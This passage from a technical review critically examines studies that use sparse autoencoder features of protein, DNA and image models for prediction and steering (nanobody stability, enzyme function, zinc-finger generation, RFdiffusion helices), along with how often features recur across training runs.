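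The weights also showed that some correct predictions relied on indirect cues. In layer 4, the top feature for helices responds to proline, which often sits at the ends of helices because it disrupts their hydrogen bonds. The top feature for disordered regions responds to the start of the protein, where many proteins are disordered. Adams and colleagues conclude that early layers lack general features for secondary structure, which would explain their lower scores.

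Melting temperature turned out to depend largely on simple amino-acid statistics. In layer 24, the features that most raised the prediction activate on arginine, tyrosine and leucine, while those that most lowered it activate on glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine. This may be why larger protein models are no better at predicting melting temperature.

Other features were harder to explain. The feature that best predicted failure in hamster cells marks a binding site for ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Adams and colleagues suggest that such proteins may disrupt the cell's metabolism, but they didn't test this. Another feature helped predict that a protein sits in the cell membrane, yet it is mostly active on runs of alanine, for no known reason. Adams and colleagues also chose which layers to discuss partly by how interpretable the features looked, so their examples are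 probably clearer than average.

### Melting temperature of nanobodies

Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and drug developers want versions that withstand heat. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga used a benchmark of 522 training, 95 validation and 147 test sequences. They fine-tuned the smallest ESM-2 model to predict melting temperature, then trained an SAE with 10,240 features on its last layer using 100,000 unlabelled nanobody sequences. They trained another SAE on the original model, before fine-tuning. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured temperatures, which is 1 if the predictions rank the sequences in the correct order.

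| | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 without fine-tuning | 0.695 | 0.739 |
| Fine-tuned ESM-2 | 0.780 | 0.787 |

With fine-tuning, the two probes perform about equally well. The score of 0.780 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.689 to 0.849, and the two sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.993. The difference is larger without fine-tuning, but with 147 sequences it could also be due to chance.

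Some test sequences are more than 80% identical to a training sequence, so Murakami and colleagues compared how the 20 features with the most extreme weights activate on these sequences and on less similar ones. The activation profiles had an average correlation of 0.81, so the features behave similarly in both groups. But separate accuracy scores would be needed to show that the predictions are equally accurate in both.

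Some of the heavily weighted features make biological sense. The one with the largest positive weight marks glutamic acid at a position that distinguishes nanobodies from ordinary antibodies and is known to affect their stability. Another marks a cysteine that forms the nanobody's main disulfide bond. Several others have no clear location in the structure and are difficult to interpret.

Murakami and colleagues also simulated nine mutations to estimate their effect on folding energy. The direction of the effect matched the probe's prediction for eight of the nine, but the size did not match. Among the mutations at three neighbouring positions in one nanobody, the probe predicted the largest gain for the one that was least helpful in the simulation. The largest simulated gain was almost 9 kcal/mol, as much as the total folding stability of many small proteins, so the simulated energies may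 be unreliable.

### Which reaction an enzyme catalyses

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a published 16,384-feature SAE for a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. They took 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes from Swiss-Prot, covering 161 reaction types, and split them at random into 3,894 training and 974 test proteins, with the same mix of reaction types in each set.

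They trained logistic regressions on the features and on the three-letter fragments in each sequence. They also ran BLASTp, the protein version of BLAST, and used the reaction type of the most similar training protein as the prediction.

| Method | First guess correct | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SAE features, on or off | 78.9% | 88.5% |
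| SAE features, strengths | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| SAE features, both | 85.6% | 90.5% |

These results don't include a probe on the model's raw activations, so they can't show whether the SAE helped. The split was also random, so many test proteins have relatives in the training set. BLASTp found a match for 851 of the 974, and its top match gave the right answer for 92% of those.

The 123 proteins without a match are a better test of what the features add to a sequence search. Hu and colleagues report that the on-or-off features gave the right type within five guesses for 62.1% of them. They also score the other 851 proteins in six groups, divided by similarity to the training set. Combining those scores with the 62.1% gives an overall accuracy of about 70% within five guesses, which is inconsistent with the 88.5% in the table.

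Hu and colleagues also removed one reaction type at a time from training and predicted which of seven broad enzyme classes its proteins belonged to. Across 60 types, predictions from the features were correct in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the three-letter fragments. The largest class, the hydrolases, makes up 23% of the benchmark, which is a better baseline than the 14.3% expected from random guessing. The features clearly help classify proteins from some unseen reaction types.

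### When a feature only marks a family

Removing a reaction type doesn't remove a protein family, because related proteins can catalyse different reactions. Many of the features that Hu and colleagues found most informative describe large groups of related proteins, such as those with the alpha/beta-hydrolase fold. No single feature is enough to determine enzyme class. The best feature for hydrolases had a mutual information of 0.025 with enzyme class, whereas a feature that identified hydrolases perfectly would score about 0.5.

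A feature can predict a property just by marking a protein family that tends to have it. Suppose half of the proteins in a dataset belong to a family from heat-loving bacteria, and 90% of that family are stable at 70 °C, compared with 10% of the other proteins. A feature that is active on a conserved glycine in every member of the family predicts stability correctly for 90% of the dataset, even if the glycine doesn't affect stability. But the feature doesn't distinguish stable members of the family from unstable ones, and an engineer who added the glycine to another protein might gain nothing.

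*RumiFold* (2026), which introduces a language model that predicts protein structures, describes an SAE trained on activations from a protein language model. About a fifth of the SAE's features match a Swiss-Prot annotation, and most of those detect a protein family or domain, often from just a few amino acids in each member.

Keeping relatives of the training proteins out of the test set stops a probe from scoring well just by recognizing families it saw in training. But the probe still learns its weights from the training set, where features that identify families are useful. In Adams and colleagues' study, one of the top features for predicting that a protein is located outside the cell is active only on cuticle proteins, which support insect exoskeletons. The prediction is correct, but the feature doesn't show how the cell exports these proteins.

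The species a protein comes from can have a similar effect. Organisms that live at high temperatures have more stable proteins and a different mix of amino acids. Proteins from the same species can have unrelated sequences, so a split by sequence identity may put some in the training set and others in the test set. Features for glutamine or arginine might therefore predict melting temperature partly by indicating the species.

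Studying variants of a single protein removes differences between families. Walton, Tsui and colleagues (2025), in *GOLF*, did this for part of myocilin, a protein in which some mutations cause glaucoma. They trained a ridge regression on ESM-2 features to predict how harmful each single amino-acid change would be. The features most associated with harmless changes are most active on valine and isoleucine, while those most associated with harmful changes are most active on residues such as threonine and phenylalanine.

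These features can't be proxies for different protein families, but the harm scores came from another model, EVE, not from measurements. Walton and colleagues conclude that such models learn biochemical rules about hydrophobicity and polarity. But the probe shows only that some ESM-2 features correlate with EVE's scores, which EVE might compute in a different way.

### Filtering structural variants with Evo 2

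Structural variants are insertions, deletions and other changes that affect at least 50 nucleotides of a genome. Programs find them by comparing a person's sequenced DNA fragments, called reads, with a reference genome, but some of the variants they report are errors. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) tested several ways of removing these errors, using 50,795 reported insertions and deletions from two people whose true variants are well known. About 12% of the reported variants were errors.

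For the SAE method, they passed the 1,000 nucleotides on either side of each variant's breakpoints through Evo 2. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 26 and chose one with 4,096 features, 64 of which are active at a time. All methods used random 80/20 splits, balanced by variant type.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Keep every reported variant | 93.8% |
| Random forest on 15 conventional measurements | 95.7% |
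| Image classifier on pictures of the aligned reads | 95.9% |
| SAE, rejecting variants that activate error-related features | 91.1% |
| SAE, neural network on features | 92.4% |

Both SAE filters scored lower than keeping every variant would. Kalra and colleagues tested the filters only on variants found with the newer of two reference genomes, but keeping every variant would score about 93.5% on that set too.

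The main reason is probably that Evo 2 received only the reference sequence, not the person's reads. The number of reads that support a variant was the best single indicator of whether it was real. If two people's reads suggest the same deletion, one with strong support and the other with weak support, the SAE features are identical. The features can indicate that a region is prone to errors, but not whether a particular variant is an error.

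The train-test split probably made the task easier, so it can't explain the poor result. The two people share many variants, so the same stretch of reference DNA can appear in both the training and the test set. Kalra and colleagues don't report a probe on Evo 2's raw activations, so it isn't clear how much signal the SAE lost. In the prophage test on bacterial genomes, a classifier on raw activations did slightly better than a single SAE feature.

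Some features were still easy to recognize. One was active on deletions of Alu elements, short sequences that occur about a million times in the human genome, and 98.7% of the deletions that activated it overlapped an annotated Alu element. Another was active almost only on variants on the X chromosome. Features like these describe where a variant lies, so they can be meaningful without being much use for deciding whether the variant is real.

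### Images unlike the training data

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, state that SAE features can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike those in the training data. Testing this would require scoring each image and measuring how well the scores separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They instead report how accurately a classifier labels unfamiliar images and how well the SAE reconstructs them. They treat low reconstruction error on unfamiliar images as a good sign, but if an SAE reconstructed them as well as familiar ones, its reconstruction error could not be used to detect them.

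For the classification test, they trained SAEs on the class tokens of DINOv2 and CLIP and on the output of ResNet, an older image classifier. They then trained linear classifiers to predict ImageNet classes from either the raw activations or the SAE features, and tested them on four other image collections. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, first with raw activations and then with SAE features.

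| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs of the same classes | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

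On the four collections of unfamiliar images, SAE features raised accuracy in 5 of the 12 comparisons and lowered it in 7, so the table only partly supports Olson and colleagues' conclusion that the features improve generalization. Even for DINOv2, where the features helped most often, average accuracy over the four collections fell from 67.6% to 66.8% because of a large drop on artworks. Olson and colleagues also say that more tuning might have improved the baseline.

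### Comparison with language models

The most thorough comparison of probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations comes from language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. Their raw-activation baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, and they tested whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved results on test data.

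With plenty of data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected features to help most under difficult conditions, so they tested four such conditions, all of which also occur in biology.

| Condition | Test on language models | Biological equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | 522 nanobodies with known melting temperatures |
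| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | About 12% of reported variants are errors |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | Annotations missing from Swiss-Prot |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Translated or altered text | Proteins from unfamiliar families |

SAE probes gave no improvement on average under any of these conditions, and with altered inputs they often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell to 0.64. A protein feature tied to one family's version of a binding site could fail in the same way on a distant family.

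Some evidence suggests that proteins differ when data are scarce. Tsui and Talreja (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* that features from a fine-tuned ESM-2 outperform or compete with the ESM-2 baseline using as few as 24 labelled sequences. Because this result includes ties, showing a general advantage would require comparing the features with several well-tuned baselines, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

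The way a probe combines tokens also affects how it compares with the baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes the maximum of each feature over the whole text, this rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns how to weight the tokens. The protein studies by Adams and colleagues and Murakami and colleagues average raw activations over the whole protein, which can hide a short signal. A baseline that learned how to weight the amino acids might therefore reduce the features' advantage in those studies.

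The evidence so far doesn't establish that features generally predict better. There is more support, especially from InterProt, for the claim that they predict about as well and show what the prediction relied on. But that claim also needs to be tested against a baseline. A linear probe on averaged activations already shows which amino acids raised or lowered its prediction, because the prediction is an average of one contribution per amino acid.

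Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe can also reveal flaws in a dataset. An SAE feature for punctuation had led them to discover that, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The advantage of SAE features is that they split a prediction into parts. An ordinary probe for nuclear proteins gives each amino acid a single score, while a feature probe can show how much of the score came from a localization signal and how much from a feature that marks a protein family.

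## Changing or replacing features inside the model

A probe can rely on information that the model doesn't use. To find out what the model does use, researchers have to change its activations while it runs and observe the output. In a replacement test, they swap the activations at one layer for the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model performs. In steering, they raise, lower or remove chosen features and look for a specific change in the output.

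### Replacing activations with reconstructions

Let $L$ be the model's average loss on its training task, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with reconstructions at one layer, and $L_0$ its loss with zeros there. The usual score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

Simon and Zou report scores of 98.4% to 100% for the six layers of ESM-2-8M. These high scores depend heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. The zeros remove all of the layer's information about the sequence and give the later layers an input unlike any in their training. If zeros raised the loss by 5, an SAE that raised it by 0.10 would score 98%. If zeros raised it by only 0.6, the same SAE would score 83%.

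Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, report the increase in loss itself, which is easier to interpret. They trained a ReLU SAE with 3,200 features on layer 3 of ESM-2-8M. On average, 18 features are active per amino acid, and 573 are dead. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.10. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, ESM-2 gives the correct amino acid about 10% less probability.

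The number of active features matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs at several sparsity levels and also used the features to predict molecular functions.

| Active features | Share recovered | Best F-measure for function |
|---|---|---|
| 1,082 | 90.5% | 0.327 |
| 330 | 80.4% | 0.332 |
| 158 | 69.8% | 0.334 |
| 76 | 56.0% | 0.335 |

The sparsest SAE lost much of the information the model uses, but its features predicted function as well as the densest SAE's did. A replacement test can therefore detect damage that a probe misses. It can't show that any single feature is interpretable, since a dictionary of uninterpretable features could reconstruct the activations equally well.

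### Editing a feature and adding the error back

To steer a model, researchers encode an activation $x$, change feature $k$ from $z_k$ to a new value $z_k^*$, and decode the result. The decoder alone would also introduce the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error, so they add back the part of $x$ that the SAE had missed, $x - \hat{x}$. Everything except the edit then cancels:

$$x^* = \hat{x}^* + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (z_k^* - z_k)\,d_k .$$

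In the introduction's worked example, raising feature 2 without this correction would have given $(12.64, 3.52, 5)$ instead of $(12, 4, 5)$, changing all three coordinates and not just the third. Adding the error back also means that an edit of size zero changes nothing, so any change in the output must come from the edit.

The new value can be a fixed number (clamping), a multiple of the old one, or zero. Multiplying has no effect where the feature is inactive, but clamping can activate it anywhere. Removing a feature tests whether the model's output depends on it for real inputs, as in Kendiukhov's experiments on Geneformer and Ro and colleagues' removal of local and global features from CLIP. Raising a feature is a weaker test because it shows only whether later layers respond to the feature's direction. The protein experiments below mostly raise features because the goal is to make the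 model produce something.

### Steering a single glycine

Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and Simon and Zou found three features that are active on glycines in this repeat. They gave ESM-2 the sequence M-G-P-P-mask-P-P, where the mask is three positions after the glycine. They clamped the three features on that glycine alone, at up to twice their largest observed values, and measured the probability ESM-2 assigned to glycine at each position.

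The probability rose at both the edited glycine and the unedited mask. In a longer sequence with several masks spaced three positions apart, the effect weakened with distance and faded out around the fifth mask.

Simon and Zou repeated the edit with three features that mark glycine in general, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. These raised the probability of glycine only at the edited position. Three arbitrarily chosen features also affected the masked position less than the periodic features did. These are good controls, because a feature that merely meant "glycine" should not affect a position three places away. They had identified the periodic features from natural proteins beforehand, so they knew which position should change.

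Simon and Zou measured the effect only by ESM-2's own probabilities. That is the right measure for a claim about what ESM-2 computes, and neither a second model nor a laboratory test would add much. The main weakness is that, by their own account, they tested only a few, somewhat constrained sequences. They chose glycine repeats because success is easy to measure there, so the experiment doesn't show what share of the 10,240 features would steer predictions in a way that fits their labels.

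### Generating zinc fingers

Villegas Garcia and Ansuini attempted something harder, which was to make ESM-2 write new sequences containing a zinc finger. In the most common type, two cysteines and two histidines hold a zinc ion, and the chain folds into a helix next to a pair of strands. They picked the two features that were active on the largest share of the amino acids labelled as zinc fingers, and followed these steps:

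1. Start from a random sequence of 22 to 60 amino acids.
2. Run ESM-2 and replace the feature's value $z_k$ with $a z_k + b$.
3. Draw a new amino acid at every position from the probabilities ESM-2 gives.
4. Feed the new sequence back in, repeat 100 times, and keep the version on which the feature was most active.

Six lengths, five values of $a$ and six values of $b$ gave 180 sequences for each choice of features. An online tool then searched these sequences for known zinc-finger motifs and for matches to Pfam, a database of protein families.

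| Features edited | Zinc-finger matches |
|---|---|
| The two best zinc-finger features | 24 |
| The best one alone | 3 |
| A random feature or random pair | 0 |
| None | 0 |

The random pair is the important control because it shows that disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't produce zinc fingers. The success rate was at most 13% with both features. With only one, it was below 2%, which is too close to the controls to be good evidence of an effect. The matching sequences had an average similarity of only 31%, so the model was not generating the same zinc finger each time.

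Both checks on the results were computational. *Protein Language Models* (Villegas Garcia, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes them as automated annotation and structure prediction. The structure predictor, ESMFold, predicted a helix with strands nearby for some of the sequences. This is not very independent evidence, because ESMFold relies on a larger model from the same ESM-2 family. Showing that the sequences bind zinc would take a laboratory experiment.

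Another control would be to shuffle the amino acids within each steered sequence and repeat the search. Steering might mainly add cysteine and histidine, and in a short sequence full of both, some will fall at the right spacing by chance.

### A second attempt, with four motifs

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) tried the approach with InterPLM's SAE for layer 4 of ESM-2-8M. For each of four motifs, they took the feature with the best F1 score and clamped it at 1 to 5 times the highest value it reaches on real proteins (up to 8 times for zinc fingers). They generated 100 sequences at each setting. They also repeated the experiment with a correction, explained below, that pulls edited activations back towards normal ones.

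| Motif and measure | No clamp | Clamp at 5 | Corrected, no clamp | Corrected, clamp at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix: share of amino acids in helices | 54% | 72% | 77% | 75% |
| Beta strand: share of amino acids in strands | 0.1% | 11% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Coiled coil: share of sequences detected | 0% | 6% | 0% | 33% |
| Zinc finger: share of sequences with any alignment to the Pfam profile | 65% | 82% | 67% | 93% |

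Steering succeeded only for helices. The coiled-coil detector was responding to long single helices rather than to coiled coils. For zinc fingers, Hinjos and Urcelay required a match to both a standard sequence pattern and the Pfam profile, and none of the 1,600 clamped sequences passed. The alignments in the table are a much weaker criterion, which 65% of sequences met without steering. Steering raised that share by adding histidine, not by completing motifs. Claims to have generated a motif therefore depend heavily on the detector and should be reported with a count from unsteered sequences.

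Even the gain in helices may come partly from how the sequences were selected. For clamped sequences, Hinjos and Urcelay kept the round out of 100 in which the feature was most active, but for unclamped sequences they kept the last round. Selecting the most active round would probably raise the helix content somewhat even without a clamp.

The zinc-finger feature recognized zinc fingers very well, with an F1 of 0.907, but didn't help generate them in this set-up. Hinjos and Urcelay's explanation is that a clamp pushes each position towards certain amino acids but can't coordinate distant positions. That push is enough to make a helix, but a zinc finger needs two cysteines and two histidines at the right distances from one another.

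This fits Hinjos and Urcelay's results but not Villegas Garcia and Ansuini's 24 matches, and differences in method could explain the gap. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini edited two features and used a more lenient detector. They also fed each round's sequence into the next, so ESM-2 could complete a partial motif. Hinjos and Urcelay masked every position in every round, so the model had no partial motif to complete. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the feature has no control over zinc fingers.

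### Activations the model never produces

Strong edits can push activations far outside the range that later layers learned to process during training. Those layers' response may then have little to do with how the model normally works.

The zinc-finger edits show how far an edit can push activations outside their normal range. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini gave every feature a direction of length 1 and added as much as 200 to the feature's value. Hinjos and Urcelay found that activations in the same model, one layer later, have a typical length of about 28. The largest edits therefore moved an activation by roughly seven times its own length, so the later layers received almost entirely the edited direction, whatever amino acid stood at that position. A zinc finger produced by such an edit shows that the direction can trigger one, but not that ESM-2 relies on the direction when it processes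 a natural protein. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini don't break down their 24 matches by edit strength, so it's unclear how many came from moderate edits.

#### Pulling edits back

Hinjos and Urcelay address this with a generative latent prior, a second network that learns which activations are normal. It makes no assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, as an SAE does. During training, they mix a real activation $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

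$$h_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and the network learns to predict $\epsilon - h$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following its predictions backwards turns noise into a realistic activation. To correct an edited activation, they mix in only some noise ($t = 0.5$ for SAE edits) and then remove it in 20 small steps, so that the result is more typical but still close to the edit.

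The network's prediction error also indicates how unusual an activation is. It was 0.87 for normal activations and rose steadily with the size of the edit, reaching 1.74 for the strongest edit. A single correction lowered it to 0.94.

They obtained those figures by steering hydrophobicity without an SAE. They subtracted the average activation of the least hydrophobic proteins from that of the most hydrophobic ones and added the resulting direction to the activation. To measure the effect, they steered some proteins up and others down and took the difference. With an edit about a quarter as long as the activation, the difference was 0.08 without the correction, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 1.58 with it. Natural proteins have a standard deviation of 0.46 on this scale. Steering charge and a measure of instability gave similar results. They used averaged directions for these properties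 and SAE features for the motifs, so the paper does not directly compare the two kinds of steering.

Even without steering, the correction made proteins more hydrophobic, by 1.15 if they started low on the scale and by 0.54 if they started high. Anyone who steered only upwards and compared proteins before and after would have wrongly attributed this increase to steering. Comparing upward with downward steering cancels it out.

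#### What happens to the protein

Hinjos and Urcelay folded every generated sequence with ESMFold, which scores its confidence in the overall shape from 0 to 1. The average score was between 0.37 and 0.65 for the starting proteins, depending on the group, and fell to between 0.23 and 0.32 after generation, even without steering or correction. The rewriting itself caused the drop. They redrew a random 10% of positions in each of 30 rounds, so about 96% of positions were redrawn at least once. Confidence held up as long as they redrew no more than about 15% of the protein, but then the steered property changed less.

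The correction was also lost when ESM-2 turned the corrected activations into amino acids and computed new activations from the resulting sequence. Hinjos and Urcelay measured these new activations and found that the corrected sequences were no more typical than the uncorrected ones. A correction can therefore greatly improve the activation without changing how natural the protein is.

Liu and colleagues report better results for the features that ProtSAE ties to known functions. In their checks, which were also computational, proteins generated after steering were more similar in structure to real proteins with the target function, and a structure predictor was more confident about them.

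#### Reading with the same network

The prior can also replace an SAE for recognizing concepts. Hinjos and Urcelay tested single units on 110 Swiss-Prot annotations, with a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best unit inside the prior averaged 0.903 on ESM-2-8M, against 0.845 for the best InterPLM feature. The prior scored higher on 104 of the 110 concepts, but a probe on up to 20 SAE features matched it on 94 of those. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the SAE too, but spread over more features, which is a problem for steering a concept with a single SAE feature.

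### Steering a structure generator

Hinjos and Urcelay suggest editing a model whose output is continuous as one way around the rewriting problem. Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) had already done this in *FoldSAE* with RFdiffusion, which designs protein backbones by starting from random positions and moving them step by step into a plausible shape. The backbone has no side chains, so another program has to choose the amino acids afterwards.

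To decide where to intervene in RFdiffusion, Szymczak and colleagues adapted a method from work on image generators. They skipped each of the model's 36 blocks in turn, by passing on the previous block's output, and compared the resulting proteins. Without one early block, the model could no longer make helices. They trained a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ on that block's output, and the SAE accounts for 99.1% of the output's variation. They then used two probes to predict from the SAE's features whether an amino acid would end up in a helix or in a strand, and kept the features that had large weights of opposite sign in the two probes.

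To make more helices, they multiplied the features that favour helices by $1+\lambda$ and those that oppose them by $1-\lambda$. With the reconstruction error added back, the edited activation is

$$x^* = x + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{favour}} z_i d_i - \sum_{i \in \text{oppose}} z_i d_i\Big).$$

The paper defines the error as $\hat{x} - x$ and then adds it, which is presumably a slip in the write-up, because this would double the error instead of cancelling it. The researchers left alone any amino acid that a probe already classified as part of a helix.

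The share of helices rose steadily with $\lambda$, and steering towards strands worked the same way. Steering with other features from the same SAE could also make backbones more exposed to water. Making them less exposed was harder, probably because RFdiffusion's proteins are already compact. A steady response across many strengths is more convincing than success at one extreme setting, where almost any edit might have a large effect.

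Szymczak and colleagues also measured how much steering damaged the designs. They converted the backbones into vectors with ESM3 and compared them with reference proteins that had a similar balance of helices and strands, so that the intended change wouldn't count as damage. Quality stayed close to that of unsteered designs up to a $\lambda$ of about 0.4 in either direction. Beyond that, quality fell, fewer designs succeeded, and some structures visibly collapsed. The safe range of $\lambda$ was narrower for exposure.

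All of these checks are computational, and the exposure figures come from backbone atoms only. The method edits a group of features at once, using probes to select which features to change and where. This shows that the group can control the number of helices, but gives little evidence of what any one feature represents. A useful comparison would be to add a probe's own direction to the original activation, without an SAE. If that controlled the number of helices equally well, the SAE would not be contributing much.

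### Steering towards enzyme activity

Drug and enzyme designers care about what a protein does, which is harder to steer and check. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* describes an attempt with ZymCTRL, a language model that generates enzymes, to design variants of alpha-amylase, which breaks down starch. The researchers used a sparse regression on activity measurements from many variants to find features associated with high or low enzyme activity. While ZymCTRL was generating new variants, they clamped the features associated with high activity at their highest observed values and removed those associated with low activity. They did this only where the features were already active, which keeps the edits close to the model's normal range.

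Of 45 experiments, 15 clamped SAE features, 17 removed them, and 13 used averaged directions instead, for comparison. Only 11 changed the predicted activity significantly, and only 4 of those, all clamping experiments, raised the median. With 45 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance.

The reported gains in activity are small and differ between the paper's table and its text. In the table, the median is 1.045 without steering and 1.139 with clamping, a rise of 0.09, but the text gives 0.13. For removal, the table implies a rise of 0.006 and the text gives 0.07. A value of 1 is the activity of the reference enzyme, so even the best method adds only about a tenth of that activity.

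These activities are also predictions, made by another protein language model, ESM-1v, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the measured variants. The researchers leave laboratory tests of the steered enzymes to future work, so the result shows only that clamping some features leads ZymCTRL to generate sequences with higher predicted activity. A predictor is least reliable on sequences unlike those it was trained on, and steering may well produce such sequences.

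The review *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025) lists other ways to get desired proteins alongside SAEs, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and changes to how a model samples its output. The amylase researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding ZymCTRL partly for high predicted activity. They then looked for positions where the retrained model gave a different amino acid a higher probability. Changing serine to leucine at position 285 raised the average predicted activity by 0.946, about ten times the gain from clamping. This gain needs a laboratory test as much as the one from clamping does, because the same predictor had supplied the reward and the retrained model may have learned to exploit the predictor's errors.

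## Repeating the training and testing untrained networks

A feature found in only one training run is weak evidence about the network, so researchers train the SAE again from different random weights to see whether it recurs. Even a feature that recurs may not be something the network learned, so they also train an SAE on a network whose own weights are random.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers pair them up by the cosine similarity of their directions,

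$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|},$$

and usually count a pair as a match if this is at least 0.7. That is far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. But 0.7 still allows an angle of 45 degrees, so matched features can respond to noticeably different inputs.

Some researchers match each feature in one SAE to its nearest neighbour in another, while others use every feature only once and choose the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one SAE has a general feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and another has two narrower ones, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). Both narrow features have a similarity of 0.8 with the general one. Both match it under the nearest-neighbour rule, but only one can under the one-to-one rule. However, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried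 both rules in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and got essentially the same share of matches.

Dead features can distort comparisons between training runs. Unless a special loss revives it, a dead feature keeps roughly its initial direction, so it will rarely match anything in another run. When most of a dictionary is dead, the comparison should include only the live features.

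### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers paired features across the two SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

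The number of missing features fell slowly with more runs. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to two seeds (the numbers that determine the random starting weights). Paulo and Belrose cite earlier figures of over 90% shared features for GPT-2, but point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK.

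The type of SAE does make a large difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each feature. The average feature had a match in about 75% of them, well above 42%, perhaps because they compared only decoder directions, used half as many features and studied a different model. They also compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features.

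| SAE type | Active features per token | Variation explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most repeatable but has the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise because it explains nearly as much variation as TopK with 64 active features and has about a third as many features that hardly ever recur. Training the TopK SAE for longer helped only to a limited extent, and about 8% of features still almost never recurred after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility, so a good score in a replacement test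 can't replace a second training run.

All of these figures come from language models, so we can't infer from them what share of the features in InterPLM or the Evo 2 SAE would reappear after retraining. The simplest way to find out would be to train the same SAE with several seeds and check whether, for example, a feature for prophages appears each time. Seed differences may also have affected Kendiukhov's test on Geneformer, in which two SAEs trained on different cells pointed to the targets of entirely different transcription factors.

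### What the unstable features represent

A feature that one training run finds and another misses can still be easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the model could use the description to pick out texts that activate it. Features found in more runs scored better on average, but a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87 even though its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

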